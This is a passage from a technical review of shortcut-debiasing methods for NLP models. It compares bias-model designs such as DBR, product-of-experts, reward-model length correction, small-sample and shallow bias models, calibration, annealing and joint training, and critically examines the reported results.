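In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) restrict the bias model's input to three words per example. They first fine-tune BERT on the task and estimate how much each word contributes to BERT's score for the correct label. The three words that contribute most become the input to the bias model, a perceptron with one hidden layer of 100 units. They train it for one epoch on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 examples.

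The perceptron reached 97.25% accuracy on MNLI with 2,000 examples and 95.68% on FEVER with 3,000. These scores are far too high to be evidence that it measures shortcuts well, which is how Li and colleagues interpret them. BERT gets about 84.5% on MNLI with both sentences in full, so a model that sees only three words can't legitimately predict the label 97% of the time.

The label probably leaks through the choice of words. Li and colleagues chose the words by their contribution to the correct label, using a BERT model trained on the same examples for 12 epochs. The perceptron also receives BERT's encodings of the words. If BERT computed these from the whole sentence pair, they would carry information about the other words. Limiting a bias model to a few words only works if neither the selection nor the encoding depends on the rest of the input or the label.

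With PoE, such an accurate bias model would leave the main model almost nothing to learn. DBR avoids this because it uses the bias model only to decide how often to mask the three words in the main model's input, masking them more often when the bias model is more confident. The main model trains on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for changing its prediction when the words are masked. Even if the bias model were certain of every example, the main model would still learn the task from the ordinary loss.

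The table compares ordinary BERT with DBR and with a version that always masks the three words and doesn't need a bias model. QQP is a set of question pairs that may or may not be duplicates, and PAWS is a challenge set for QQP made of pairs with high word overlap.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Always mask | DBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| HANS | 62.4% | 67.4% | 68.6% |
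| MNLI hard | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| FEVER | 85.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 55.1% | 55.1% | 59.2% |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 63.1% | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| QQP | 91.0% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| PAWS | 33.5% | 41.2% | 41.8% |

Most of the gain on HANS and PAWS comes from masking alone. The bias model matters most on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric, where it accounts for the entire 4.1-point gain. Li and colleagues report no standard deviations and may not have trained their own baseline, since their first five scores for ordinary BERT are identical to those Sanh and colleagues published in 2020. DBR is therefore weak evidence about how strong a bias model should be, although it does show that a method other than PoE can tolerate a very strong one.

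The 2026 SNLI study by Mathew uses a hypothesis-only bias model with 14 million parameters, the same size as the main model. The study can't show whether that size is right, because its comparison of debiasing strengths is simulated. Its main measure, agreement with the bias model, is also a poor guide to shortcut reliance, because two models agree whenever both are right. Mathew reports the bias model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%, but only the lower figure is consistent with the other results. At that accuracy, a perfect classifier would agree with the bias model 45.8% of the time, slightly more often than the debiased model did.

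### Length in reward models

The same idea applies to reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers for which people have chosen the one they prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model scores answers higher for being long, the language model learns to be wordy.

The preference for longer answers in the data can be mild. In the test pairs used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the preferred answer was the longer one 58% of the time. But a reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma2-9B picked the preferred answer in 80.9% of pairs where that answer was longer and only 47.6% where it was shorter.

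PoE carries over directly. The usual reward model gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is the score. Adding a bias model with scores $b$ gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big((r_A - r_B) + (b_A - b_B)\big)$$

This is the two-class formula from earlier, with $b_A - b_B$ as the bias model's logit.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used PoE with a 7-billion-parameter main model and a 560-million-parameter bias model. Their bias model reads the whole answer. To keep it focused on length, they relied on its smaller size, a higher learning rate and random noise added to each word's representation.

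These limits were probably too loose. The bias model picked the preferred answer 66.6% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the main model. Always choosing the longer answer would be right about 58% of the time if the data here resembled the pairs of Zhao, Cai and colleagues, which come from the same collection. A bias model that does so much better must have learned something besides length, and some of that is likely genuine signal.

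Shen and colleagues also tested sizes from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The two models' accuracies rose from about 57% to 67% and stayed within one percentage point of each other. The paper doesn't make clear whether both models changed size, so the test can't show which bias model works best.

The method still reduced length bias. In one experiment, a language model trained with the debiased reward model wrote answers 15% shorter than one trained with an ordinary reward model, but 14% longer than before reinforcement learning. Human judges slightly preferred the model trained with the debiased reward, with a win rate of 57.5% when ties count as half. The rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one reward model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another.

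### Linear and flexible models of length

A stricter option is to give the bias model only the answer's length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this after training, without changing the reward model. It estimates the average reward for answers of each length and subtracts it, so the new score shows how an answer compares with a typical answer of the same length.

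Three ways to correct for length were compared on 33 reward models. The simplest subtracts 0.001 points per character. The second subtracts the average reward of answers with similar lengths. The third fits a weighted straight line around each length, which lets the overall curve bend. The average absolute rank correlation between length and reward was 0.293 without correction, 0.209 with the fixed penalty, 0.039 with local averages and 0.023 with local lines.

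The fixed penalty does badly because reward models use different scales, so the same penalty barely affects some and makes others score short answers higher. The problem is more that the penalty isn't fitted to each reward model than that it has too little capacity, since a straight line with a slope fitted to each model would adapt to its scale.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues tested whether predicting reward from length requires a curve rather than a straight line. They trained an ordinary reward model, fit a second model to predict its scores from length, and then trained the reward model further with a penalty for correlating with those predictions. Their standard length model is a neural network with about 6,400 parameters. The reward it predicts rises almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), then levels off and sometimes falls slightly.

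They then used each reward model to choose the best of eight answers from a language model based on Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with reference answers, and the win rate in the table is corrected for GPT-4's own bias toward longer answers.

| Length model | Corrected win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 67.1% | 722 |
| Convolutional network | 71.2% | 516 |
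| Simple neural network | 71.4% | 550 |
| Straight line | 71.7% | 501 |
| Residual network (standard) | 72.6% | 543 |

Without debiasing, the win rate was 68.3% or 69.3%, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct. A straight line gave most of the improvement and beat two of the three neural networks. The residual network's 0.9-point lead could easily be noise, since the test has only 805 prompts and the paper reports no repeated runs. The polynomial did worse than no correction, perhaps because polynomials can behave erratically at extreme lengths.

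When length is the only input, a more flexible bias model seems to bring little benefit and little danger. Even a perfect model of length can't learn whether an answer is correct. The 6,400-parameter network also worked when Zhao, Cai and colleagues used the reward model for reinforcement learning. The corrected win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4%, and answers became 22% shorter.

### When length carries real quality

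Removing all correlation with length makes sense only if length is purely a shortcut. Huang and colleagues assume that, on average, the true difference in quality between two answers doesn't depend on their lengths. Zhao, Cai and colleagues question this assumption. People often prefer a thorough explanation to a brief, vague one, and some prompts ask for detail. If longer answers are better because they contain more useful information, subtracting the average effect of length will penalize that information too.

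Many common measures can't detect this mistake. Debiasing reduced the Gemma2-9B reward model's accuracy from 80.9% to 69.1% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and raised it from 47.6% to 66.4% where they preferred the shorter one. We would want this more even result if length were irrelevant, but if length carries some genuine signal, even a good reward model might do better on the first group. Similarly, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between length and reward in models trained to have no length bias, but these figures alone don't show how much of the correlation is unjustified.

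Comparisons with human judgments are more informative. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank up to 184 language models, and found that correcting for length generally brought the rankings closer to those from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers and vote for the better one. This suggests that much, though not necessarily all, of the length effect in those reward models was a shortcut. That share could differ between requests for a one-word answer and requests for a detailed plan.

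Giving the bias model the prompt as well as the length wouldn't solve this. It would learn that longer answers tend to win when the user asks for detail, and PoE would then subtract an effect that the reward model should keep. It might be better to fit the length model on pairs of answers with the same content, one concise and one padded. A preference for the padded answer could not come from extra information, so subtracting it should do less harm.

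## Restricting training data, training time and layers, and controlling confidence

Hiding part of the input only works if researchers know which part holds the shortcut. If they don't, the bias model needs the full input, but it doesn't have to be small. A full-size BERT trained on very few examples, or only briefly, may learn a dataset's shortcuts and little else. The lower layers of a fully trained BERT may also capture the shortcuts and little else. Like using a small bias model, these methods all depend on the shortcut being easier to learn than the task.

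### A full-size model trained on 2,000 examples

Utama and colleagues tested this assumption with a shortcut they created. They added a number representing a label to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. The number matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those pairs, depending on the experiment, and a wrong label in the rest. They then fine-tuned BERT-base on the whole dataset and, during training, tested it on two sets of pairs, one where the number was always right and one where it was always wrong.

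Within 10,000 training steps, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on the first set and fell to almost 0% on the second, so at that point it was relying almost entirely on the number. It later learned much of the task but still relied partly on the number. When the number was right 90% of the time in training, BERT finished with 97.1% on the first set and 61.7% on the second.

An early checkpoint still makes a poor bias model because it isn't confident enough. After one pass over 5,000 examples, BERT gave most of its predicted labels a probability of about 0.4, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Subtracting such predictions changes very little. Three passes over 2,000 examples made BERT much more confident, and it still relied on the shortcut.

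To choose the amount of training for each dataset, they tried 500 to 2,000 examples and one to five epochs. They looked for a bias model that got 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not seen right and gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. Neither criterion requires a challenge set. They chose 2,000 examples and three epochs for MNLI, 500 examples and five epochs for FEVER, and 500 examples and four epochs for the question-pair dataset QQP.

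The 2,000 examples are about 0.5% of MNLI, so the bias model wasn't trained on nearly all of the pairs it makes predictions for. It can't have memorized those pairs. Memorization was the problem with Dagaev and colleagues' full-size bias model.

The table compares this bias model with hand-built ones that target word overlap. Ordinary BERT scored 61.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI.

| Method | HANS, hand-built bias model | HANS, 2,000-example bias model | MNLI, 2,000-example bias model |
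|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 68.6% | 81.4% |
| PoE | 67.9% | 68.5% | 80.7% |
| Self-distillation | 69.1% | 67.7% | 83.9% |

The results for hand-built bias models come from earlier papers, and differences of about a point on HANS mean little. The results suggest that a copy of BERT with very little training worked about as well on HANS as a bias model designed for that shortcut. However, it lowered MNLI accuracy more than the hand-built bias model did with PoE, which kept accuracy at 82.9%.

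The drop in performance was larger still on QQP. With PoE, the F1 score for duplicate questions fell from 87.9 to 77.4 on ordinary data, compared with 84.3 for a hand-built bias model. On the challenge set PAWS, F1 rose from 17.6 to 69.4 for non-duplicates but fell from 48.7 to 44.1 for duplicates. The hand-built bias model improved both, to 61.2 and 50.3. Some of the larger gain on non-duplicates probably came from the model answering "not a duplicate" more often.

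A generic bias model might also help with shortcuts that nobody has identified. Utama and colleagues tested the self-distilled MNLI models on four other datasets of the same kind. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points with the 2,000-example bias model and 0.4 points with the overlap model, although the overlap model lowered accuracy on two of the four datasets. The differences are small but in the expected direction.

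### How pure and how reliable such a bias model is

Training on a small random sample could give a different bias model every time. Utama and colleagues trained ten bias models on MNLI with different samples and seeds. One learned nothing and stayed at 33% accuracy, which is easy to notice and fix by drawing another sample. The other nine scored between 61% and 65%. They got 79% to 85% right on pairs that a simple overlap classifier also gets right, and 56% to 59% on pairs that it gets wrong.

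The gap confirms that these models use overlap. But a model that used only overlap would get almost none of the second group right, and these models got well over half. Some of that accuracy could come from other shortcuts, such as negation. Some of it probably comes from genuine signal, which would help explain the loss of accuracy on MNLI.

Other researchers have had mixed success with the method. Xiong and colleagues repeated it with PoE and got 80.7% on MNLI and 69.0% on HANS, almost the same as the original results. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) had trouble getting PoE and the debiased focal loss to converge with this kind of bias model. They suspect the method is sensitive to the choice of bias model.

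Where the focal loss did work, they could compare the 2,000-example approach with TinyBERT. The table gives accuracy on two types of non-entailed HANS pairs, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Bias model | Rearranged words | Copied run of words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 ± 18.8 | 6.5 ± 3.0 |
| BERT trained on a small sample | 57.1 ± 13.0 | 38.4 ± 16.4 |
| TinyBERT trained on all the data | 75.3 ± 4.8 | 45.9 ± 6.9 |

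TinyBERT did better on both types, though only the difference on the first is clearly larger than chance. Its results also varied less. But a model could also score higher on non-entailed pairs by answering "non-entailment" more often, so this is only moderate evidence that a small model is the better choice.

Mendelson and Belinkov also trained a simple classifier to detect word overlap from the main model's internal representations. Overlap was easier to detect after debiasing than before. Debiasing had changed how the main model used overlap but had not removed it from the representations.

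No bias model helps much if the training data has too few counterexamples to the shortcut. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (2023) applied the method of Utama and colleagues to RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on versions of MNLI and QQP with stronger shortcuts than usual, and accuracy on the counterexamples barely improved. Sanh and colleagues found the same when their artificial digit almost always indicated the correct label.

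### Which examples the bias model should see

Utama and colleagues don't report how the main model's accuracy changes with the size of the sample. The closest thing to a test is an image classification study, *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022). It used three datasets in which only 1% of the training images were counterexamples. In the first, each digit nearly always has its own colour. The second contains young and old faces, and nearly all the young ones are female and nearly all the old ones male. The third contains cats and dogs, with colour as the shortcut.

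They removed part of the bias model's training data but did not change the main model's data. The table gives the main model's accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helps.

| Ordinary examples kept | Counterexamples kept | Digits | Faces | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
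| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |

The second row amounts to training the bias model on a random fifth of the data, which improves the main model by 5 to 8 points. Removing the same number of counterexamples but keeping every ordinary example improves it by 17 to 26 points. A random sample therefore helps by giving the bias model fewer counterexamples to learn from, but hurts by giving it fewer examples of the shortcut.

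Counterexamples do this much damage despite being rare because the bias model trains long enough to learn from them. Lee and colleagues found that bias models gradually learn the genuine signal during training. In the face dataset, every test image is a counterexample, so a model that relied only on gender would get them all wrong. The bias model from Learning from Failure got 55.8% of them right by the end of training.

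That bias model already used a loss meant to prevent this. If $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label, the loss and its gradient are

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla\,\text{loss} = p_y^{\,q}\;\nabla(-\log p_y)$$

The factor $p_y^{\,q}$ gives more weight to examples the model already gets right. Most of these follow the shortcut, so the model relies on it more. The results on the faces suggest that this slows the learning of genuine signal but does not prevent it.

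Lee and colleagues therefore filter the data first. They train five temporary bias models for 1,000 steps each, compared with 50,000 for the main model. They remove an example from the final bias model's training data if at least three of the five models give its correct label a probability below 99%. They use five models because a single model may learn only part of a shortcut. When the shortcut is gender, for example, a model may learn hairstyle but not make-up.

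On the face images, the filter removed about three quarters of the counterexamples and 8% of the ordinary examples. The final bias model's accuracy on counterexamples fell from 55.8% to 38.0%, and the main model's rose from 69.2% to 75.1%. Across the three datasets and a fourth with pictures of people's activities, the main model gained 3 to 10 points.

A stricter filter removed 98% of the counterexamples but also 43% of the ordinary examples, and the main model reached only 70.0% accuracy on the faces. Averaging five bias models trained on unfiltered data didn't help on the faces either (69.1%), because all five learned the genuine signal.

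More data also helps when the bias model trains on generated images that nearly all follow the shortcut. When Ciranni and colleagues increased the number of generated images per class from 100 to 2,000, the main model's accuracy on the worst-performing group of bird pictures rose from 86.3% to 90.8%. A small sample is useful mainly when researchers can't separate the counterexamples from the rest.

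*Echoes* (2023) gives some further support for training on part of the data. Bias models trained on 20% of UrbanCars, an image dataset, lost less than 8% of their accuracy on images that follow the shortcut. But a model can also classify those images correctly by using the genuine signal, so this doesn't show that the smaller sample made the bias model rely more exclusively on the shortcut.

### How long to train a small bias model

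Stopping a TinyBERT bias model's training early seems to hurt debiasing, although it should help if bias models learn the genuine signal late. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, trained TinyBERT bias models for different numbers of steps and combined them with BERT-base by PoE, adding some of the ordinary loss.

| Training steps for the bias models | MNLI | HANS |
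|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 83.8% | 68.0% |
| 10,000 | 83.3% | 71.0% |
| Three full epochs (about 38,000) | 82.7% | 72.6% |

Training the bias models longer raised accuracy on HANS by 4.6 points and lowered it on MNLI by 1.1. The bias models showed no sign of becoming too strong for HANS, probably because a model with 4 million parameters can't learn much of the task however long it trains. A full-size model doesn't have this limit, so it needs a small training sample or a short training run. One kind of limit can apparently replace another, but a bias model with several limits may be too weak.

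Jeon and colleagues trained a separate bias model, called a bias expert, for each label. The expert for "contradiction", for example, is a TinyBERT that learns only to tell contradictions from everything else. They found that these experts learned shortcuts faster, and the genuine signal more slowly, than a model that chooses among all three labels. The network is the same in both cases, so what a model learns first depends on its training objective as well as its capacity.

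They also push each expert further towards the shortcut. An ordinary TinyBERT trains first and gives each example a value $q$, which is high if the example is easy. With $s$ as the strength of the push, an expert then uses these weights:

$$\text{weight} = \begin{cases} q^{\,s} & \text{if the example has the expert's label} \\ (1-q)^{\,s} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The "contradiction" expert therefore concentrates on easy contradictions, many of which contain a negation word, and on difficult examples of the other labels. With $s=0$, every example counts equally and the main model gets 70.0% on HANS. The score peaks at 72.6% with $s=0.2$. At higher values of $s$, accuracy falls on both HANS and MNLI. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to the main model getting smaller updates, the same explanation Sanh and colleagues gave for the failure of their largest bias model.

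Most of the gain on HANS seems to be real improvement. Replacing three ordinary TinyBERTs with the experts raised the main model's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 42.7% to 51.8%, while accuracy on entailed pairs fell by only about one point. The exact size of the lead is less certain, because several choices each changed the HANS score by about three points. Combining the experts' outputs with a different formula lowered it to 69.6%, and leaving out a correction for unequal class sizes lowered it to 69.4%. Part of the lead may therefore come from settings that happened to suit HANS.

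### Using the main model's lower layers

A bias model can also be shallow. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attach a small classifier to the third of BERT-base's twelve layers and use it as the bias model. They expect the lower layers to contain mostly information about words and syntax, which is enough for many shortcuts but not for the task.

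The classifier adds only about half a million parameters, but that count is a poor measure of its capacity because the classifier also relies on everything the first three layers compute. Depth is the main limit on its capacity, and there is little evidence about how deep such a bias model should be. Ghaddar and colleagues tried layers 2 to 5 and report only that 3 and 4 worked about equally well. They give no per-layer scores, and they chose their settings on the challenge sets.

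The two models train at the same time. The method reweights an example for the main model only if the bias model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8. It also adds random noise to the third layer's output, with more noise on the words that the bias model relies on most.

The method also reduces the weight of some examples in the bias model's loss. If the main model gives an example's correct label a probability below 0.5, that probability becomes the example's weight. The bias model therefore learns little from examples on which the main model still does poorly. The table shows the effect of removing each part of the method.

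| Version | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5% | 62.4% | 85.6% | 55.1% | 91.0% | 33.5% |
| Full method | 83.2% | 71.2% | 86.9% | 63.8% | 90.2% | 46.5% |
| No noise | 83.7% | 68.6% | 85.5% | 61.6% | 90.4% | 42.4% |
| No restraint on the bias model | 81.5% | 64.6% | 83.9% | 60.3% | 89.3% | 39.7% |
| No reweighting for the main model | 84.0% | 62.8% | 85.1% | 57.4% | 91.0% | 36.7% |

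Without the restraint, accuracy falls on all six test sets, as we would expect if the bias model had become too strong. One MNLI pair, "his knees were bothering him" and "He was in tip-top condition", is a contradiction with no negation word and little overlap, so a pure shortcut model should get it wrong. The restrained bias model gave "contradiction" a probability of about zero, while the unrestrained one gave it 0.77, so the unrestrained model had learned some genuine signal even from the third layer.

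Without the restraint, the bias model's accuracy on MNLI rose only from 67.9% to 69.7%, which would not have revealed the problem. The share of training examples that it got right with high confidence rose more, from 18% to 23%. Reweighting takes those examples away from the main model, so the bias model's confidence matters as well as its accuracy.

### Confidence is separate from capacity

Two bias models can make the same predictions with different confidence. Dividing a model's logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, makes it less confident if $T$ is above 1 and more confident if $T$ is below 1. The model's ranking of the labels and its accuracy stay the same. But PoE then subtracts $w/T$ instead of $w$, so the main model learns something different.

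Utama and colleagues think it is particularly important for the bias model to be overconfident, so that it clearly marks the examples that follow a shortcut. Xiong and colleagues argue instead that its confidence should be accurate, and prove a theorem about what happens when it isn't.

The theorem applies to two equally common classes. It assumes that the shortcut and the genuine signal are independent given the label, and that the main model learns the best possible answer under the debiased loss. Among all inputs for which the bias model gives the first class the same probability $l$, the calibration error is the absolute difference between $l$ and the actual share that belongs to the first class. Debiasing performance is the share of these inputs on which the main model gives the answer that the genuine signal alone would give.

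The main condition is that these inputs have similar shortcuts, meaning that the true probability of the first class given the shortcut alone is within $\varepsilon$ of a common value $l_0$ for all of them. Once the calibration error passes a threshold $\delta$, debiasing performance can't improve as the error grows, though the proof doesn't establish that it strictly declines.

The threshold depends on how certain the genuine signal is. Let $c$ be the lowest probability that the genuine signal ever gives to the class it favours. Then

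$$\delta < 2\varepsilon \quad \text{if} \quad c < \frac12 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2l_0(1-l_0)+2\varepsilon^2}$$

If $c$ is larger than this, $\delta$ lies between $C$ and $C+2\varepsilon$, where

$$C = l_0-\varepsilon-\frac{l_0+\varepsilon}{(l_0+\varepsilon)+(1-l_0-\varepsilon)\,\frac{c}{1-c}}$$

In the worked example with two features, the shortcut justifies a probability of 90% and the genuine signal is right 80% of the time, so $l_0=0.9$ and $c=0.8$. With $\varepsilon$ close to zero, $C$ is about 0.21. The bias model's probability can therefore fall from 90% to 69% before the main model's answers change, the same limit as in the worked example. It can rise only to 97.3% before the main model starts to learn the shortcut in reverse.

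The condition about similar shortcuts limits what the theorem implies about capacity. If a bias model has learned the genuine signal, it will give the same probability to inputs with quite different shortcuts. That makes $\varepsilon$ large, so the threshold may be too high to matter. Good calibration doesn't solve this problem, because a bias model that predicts perfectly from the whole input is perfectly calibrated but leaves the main model nothing to learn.

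### What recalibration changes in practice

Xiong and colleagues tested two ways of correcting a frozen bias model's confidence. Temperature scaling fits the single number $T$. The Dirichlet calibrator fits a linear transformation of the log-probabilities, so it can also change which label is most probable. The table gives PoE results, with standard deviations over five runs. The challenge set is HANS for the first two bias models, a set of MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong for the third, and version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric for the fourth.

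| Bias model | Correction | Calibration error | In-distribution accuracy | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples | None | 7.4% | 80.7 ± 0.2 | 69.0 ± 2.4 |
| | Temperature | 3.1% | 82.1 ± 0.2 | 69.9 ± 1.6 |
| | Dirichlet | 1.5% | 82.3 ± 0.3 | 70.7 ± 1.0 |
| Overlap features | None | 9.8% | 82.8 ± 0.4 | 68.1 ± 3.4 |
| | Temperature | 7.7% | 83.9 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 2.8 |
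| | Dirichlet | 4.5% | 84.1 ± 0.3 | 70.7 ± 1.5 |
| Hypothesis only | None | 3.0% | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 79.4 ± 0.4 |
| | Temperature | 2.4% | 82.9 ± 0.3 | 79.6 ± 0.4 |
| | Dirichlet | 0.9% | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 79.4 ± 0.2 |
| Claim only (FEVER) | None | 7.1% | 84.0 ± 1.0 | 62.0 ± 1.3 |
| | Temperature | 6.2% | 82.0 ± 0.9 | 63.3 ± 0.9 |
| | Dirichlet | 1.7% | 87.1 ± 1.0 | 65.9 ± 1.1 |

On MNLI, the most reliable benefit is higher in-distribution accuracy. The first two bias models were overconfident, and correcting this raised the main model's MNLI accuracy by more than a point. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, so the correction made it more confident, and MNLI accuracy fell slightly. Performance on HANS improved in every case, but each gain was within the variation between runs.

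The Dirichlet calibrator produced the clearest gain on a challenge set, 3.9 points on FEVER-Symmetric. Better confidence estimates may not be the only cause, because the calibrator also raised the accuracy of the claim-only model from 60.6% to 62.7%, and that of the bias model with overlap features from 54.8% to 69.9%. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test of confidence because it doesn't change accuracy, and it gained at most 1.3 points on the challenge sets.

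The comparison for the 2,000-example model has another weakness. Xiong and colleagues used the main model from the second-to-last epoch when they had recalibrated the bias model, but don't say they did the same when they hadn't. On photographs of nine kinds of object, recalibration made no consistent difference. They suggest this is because the genuine signal is more certain in images, which would raise the threshold in the theorem.

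### Whether the bias model should be overconfident

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Utama and colleagues set out to fix a bias model that gave its predicted labels a probability of about 0.4, which is too low to subtract much of a shortcut. Underconfidence is also an error under the theorem, so both views support making that model more confident.

They disagree about how far to go. A bias model that is right 60% to 70% of the time but gives nearly all its predictions a probability above 0.9 is overconfident by design. Utama and colleagues do not compare it with a calibrated version of the same model. The recalibration results are the only direct comparison, and they modestly favour calibration, with clearly higher accuracy on MNLI and no loss on HANS.

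Even that comparison may understate the difference. If a model with 63% accuracy made more than 90% of its predictions with confidence above 0.9, its calibration error would be at least about 12% by the measure in the table. The copy that Xiong and colleagues trained had an error of 7.4%, so it was probably less overconfident than the original criterion requires.

Overconfidence may also explain the poor results on QQP. With two classes, an accuracy of 65% corresponds to log-odds of about 0.6, while a probability of 0.9 corresponds to 2.2. If the QQP bias model met both selection criteria, PoE subtracted more than three times as much on a typical pair as the bias model's accuracy justified. The main model would then learn to answer against the shortcut, which would explain why it lost accuracy on ordinary duplicates and gained accuracy on the non-duplicates in PAWS. This could be tested by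 checking PAWS scores after temperature scaling the bias model.

An overconfident bias model is also harder to notice than an underconfident one, because a main model that has reversed the shortcut can still score well on a challenge set. This is a good reason to calibrate the bias model even when the measured gains are small.

### Annealing

Utama and colleagues do weaken their bias model, but only gradually, as the main model trains. They call this annealing. At step $t$ of $T_{\max}$, they raise the bias model's probabilities to a power $\lambda_t$ and rescale them to sum to one:

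$$b_k^{(t)} = \frac{b_k^{\lambda_t}}{\sum_j b_j^{\lambda_t}}, \qquad \lambda_t = 1-(1-\lambda_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T_{\max}}$$

The power starts at 1 and falls linearly to $\lambda_{\min}$, which they set to 0.8. Suppose the bias model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the other two labels 0.025 each. By the end of training, the 0.95 has become 0.90, so under reweighting the example's weight has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. With $\lambda_{\min}=0$, all three probabilities would end at one third, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

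Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them to sum to 1 is the same as multiplying the logits by that power. Annealing the power to 0.8 is therefore equivalent to using a final temperature of 1.25. But temperature scaling fits the temperature $T$ to the data, while annealing uses a fixed schedule whether or not the bias model is overconfident.

This helps in the overconfident case of the worked example, where the main model had learned a weight of −1.10 on the shortcut and 0.69 on the genuine signal, so it followed the shortcut in reverse. If PoE subtracts only 80% as much, the weights become −0.44 and 0.83, and the main model follows the genuine signal again.

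Annealing can do harm if the bias model's confidence is accurate but the model has learned too much of the genuine signal. In the case where the bias model captured all of the shortcut and 90% of the genuine signal, the main model kept a weight of 0 on the shortcut and 0.14 on the genuine signal. Annealing raises these to 0.44 and 0.39. The main model regains some genuine signal but more of the shortcut, which now determines its answers whenever the two disagree. Sanh and colleagues' mixed loss carries a similar risk.

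Annealing moved most results part of the way back towards ordinary BERT. With PoE, it raised accuracy on MNLI from 80.7% to 81.9% and lowered it on HANS from 68.5% to 66.8%. On non-entailed HANS pairs where the hypothesis copies a run of words from the premise, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 28.6%, still above ordinary BERT's 7.4%. On QQP, F1 for duplicates rose from 77.4 to 80.7, while F1 for non-duplicates in PAWS fell from 69.4 to 59.8. With reweighting, however, annealing raised HANS accuracy from 68.6% to 69.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

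Utama and colleagues also varied $\lambda_{\min}$ from 1 to 0 on QQP with reweighting, and scores on PAWS fell as it decreased. The trade-off with ordinary accuracy was still reasonable at 0.6, but at 0 the main model was back at the level of ordinary BERT. It had trained with a useful bias model for much of the run, but returned to the shortcut once the bias model faded out. Utama and colleagues therefore recommend keeping $\lambda_{\min}$ at about 0.6 or 0.8.

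## Training the two models together, and which one learns the shortcut

A frozen bias model can't unlearn any genuine signal it has picked up, and PoE subtracts that signal from the main model. Training both models at once might avoid this by letting them divide the features. In 2020, Clark and colleagues proposed mixed capacity ensembling, which trains a smaller model and a larger one together. They expected the smaller model to learn the shortcut because they assumed that very simple patterns are unlikely to hold outside the training data.

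### The joint loss

Write $b_k$ and $p_k$ for the bias model's and main model's outputs for class $k$, and $\pi_k$ for the share of training examples in that class. The method computes one prediction from both models and another from the bias model alone:

$$\hat{p}_k \propto \pi_k\, p_k\, b_k, \qquad \hat{b}_k \propto \pi_k\, b_k, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \hat{p}_y - 0.2\,\log \hat{b}_y$$

The first term of the loss is ordinary PoE, with the class frequencies kept separate. The second rewards the bias model for predicting the label by itself. The main model has no such term, so if both models can learn a feature, the loss is slightly lower when the bias model is the one that learns it.

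With unlimited data and a flexible main model, this loss has the same optimum as training the bias model first and then freezing it. The main model can always make up for whatever the bias model misses, so at the optimum the bias model predicts as well as it can on its own and the main model learns the rest. If joint training helps, it must be because training stops before reaching that optimum or because of some further constraint.

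Once the two models together predict an example well, the first loss term hardly changes the bias model any more. Only the second term still trains it, at a fifth of the usual strength. If the main model learns a feature early, training therefore pushes the bias model much less to learn it too.

### How the method penalizes duplicated information

The further constraint is that the two models' outputs should be independent once the label is known. If they are, Bayes' rule gives

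$$P(y \mid x_h, x_l) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x_h)\,P(y \mid x_l)}{P(y)}$$

where $x_h$ and $x_l$ are the outputs of the larger and smaller model. In other words, multiplying the best prediction from each output and dividing by the class frequency gives the best prediction from both. Clark and colleagues use this in reverse. They force the ensemble to combine the two models in exactly this way, so that it predicts well only if the outputs really are independent.

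For each training batch, the method fits a small linear classifier for each model that predicts the label from that model's outputs (one number per class) alone. The ensemble then multiplies the classifiers' predictions. The gradient passes back through the fitting step, so each model's updates account for how changes in its outputs would change its classifier. Batches contain at least 256 examples to keep the fit reasonably stable. At test time there are no labels to fit to, so the method uses classifiers fitted beforehand on a large sample of training data.

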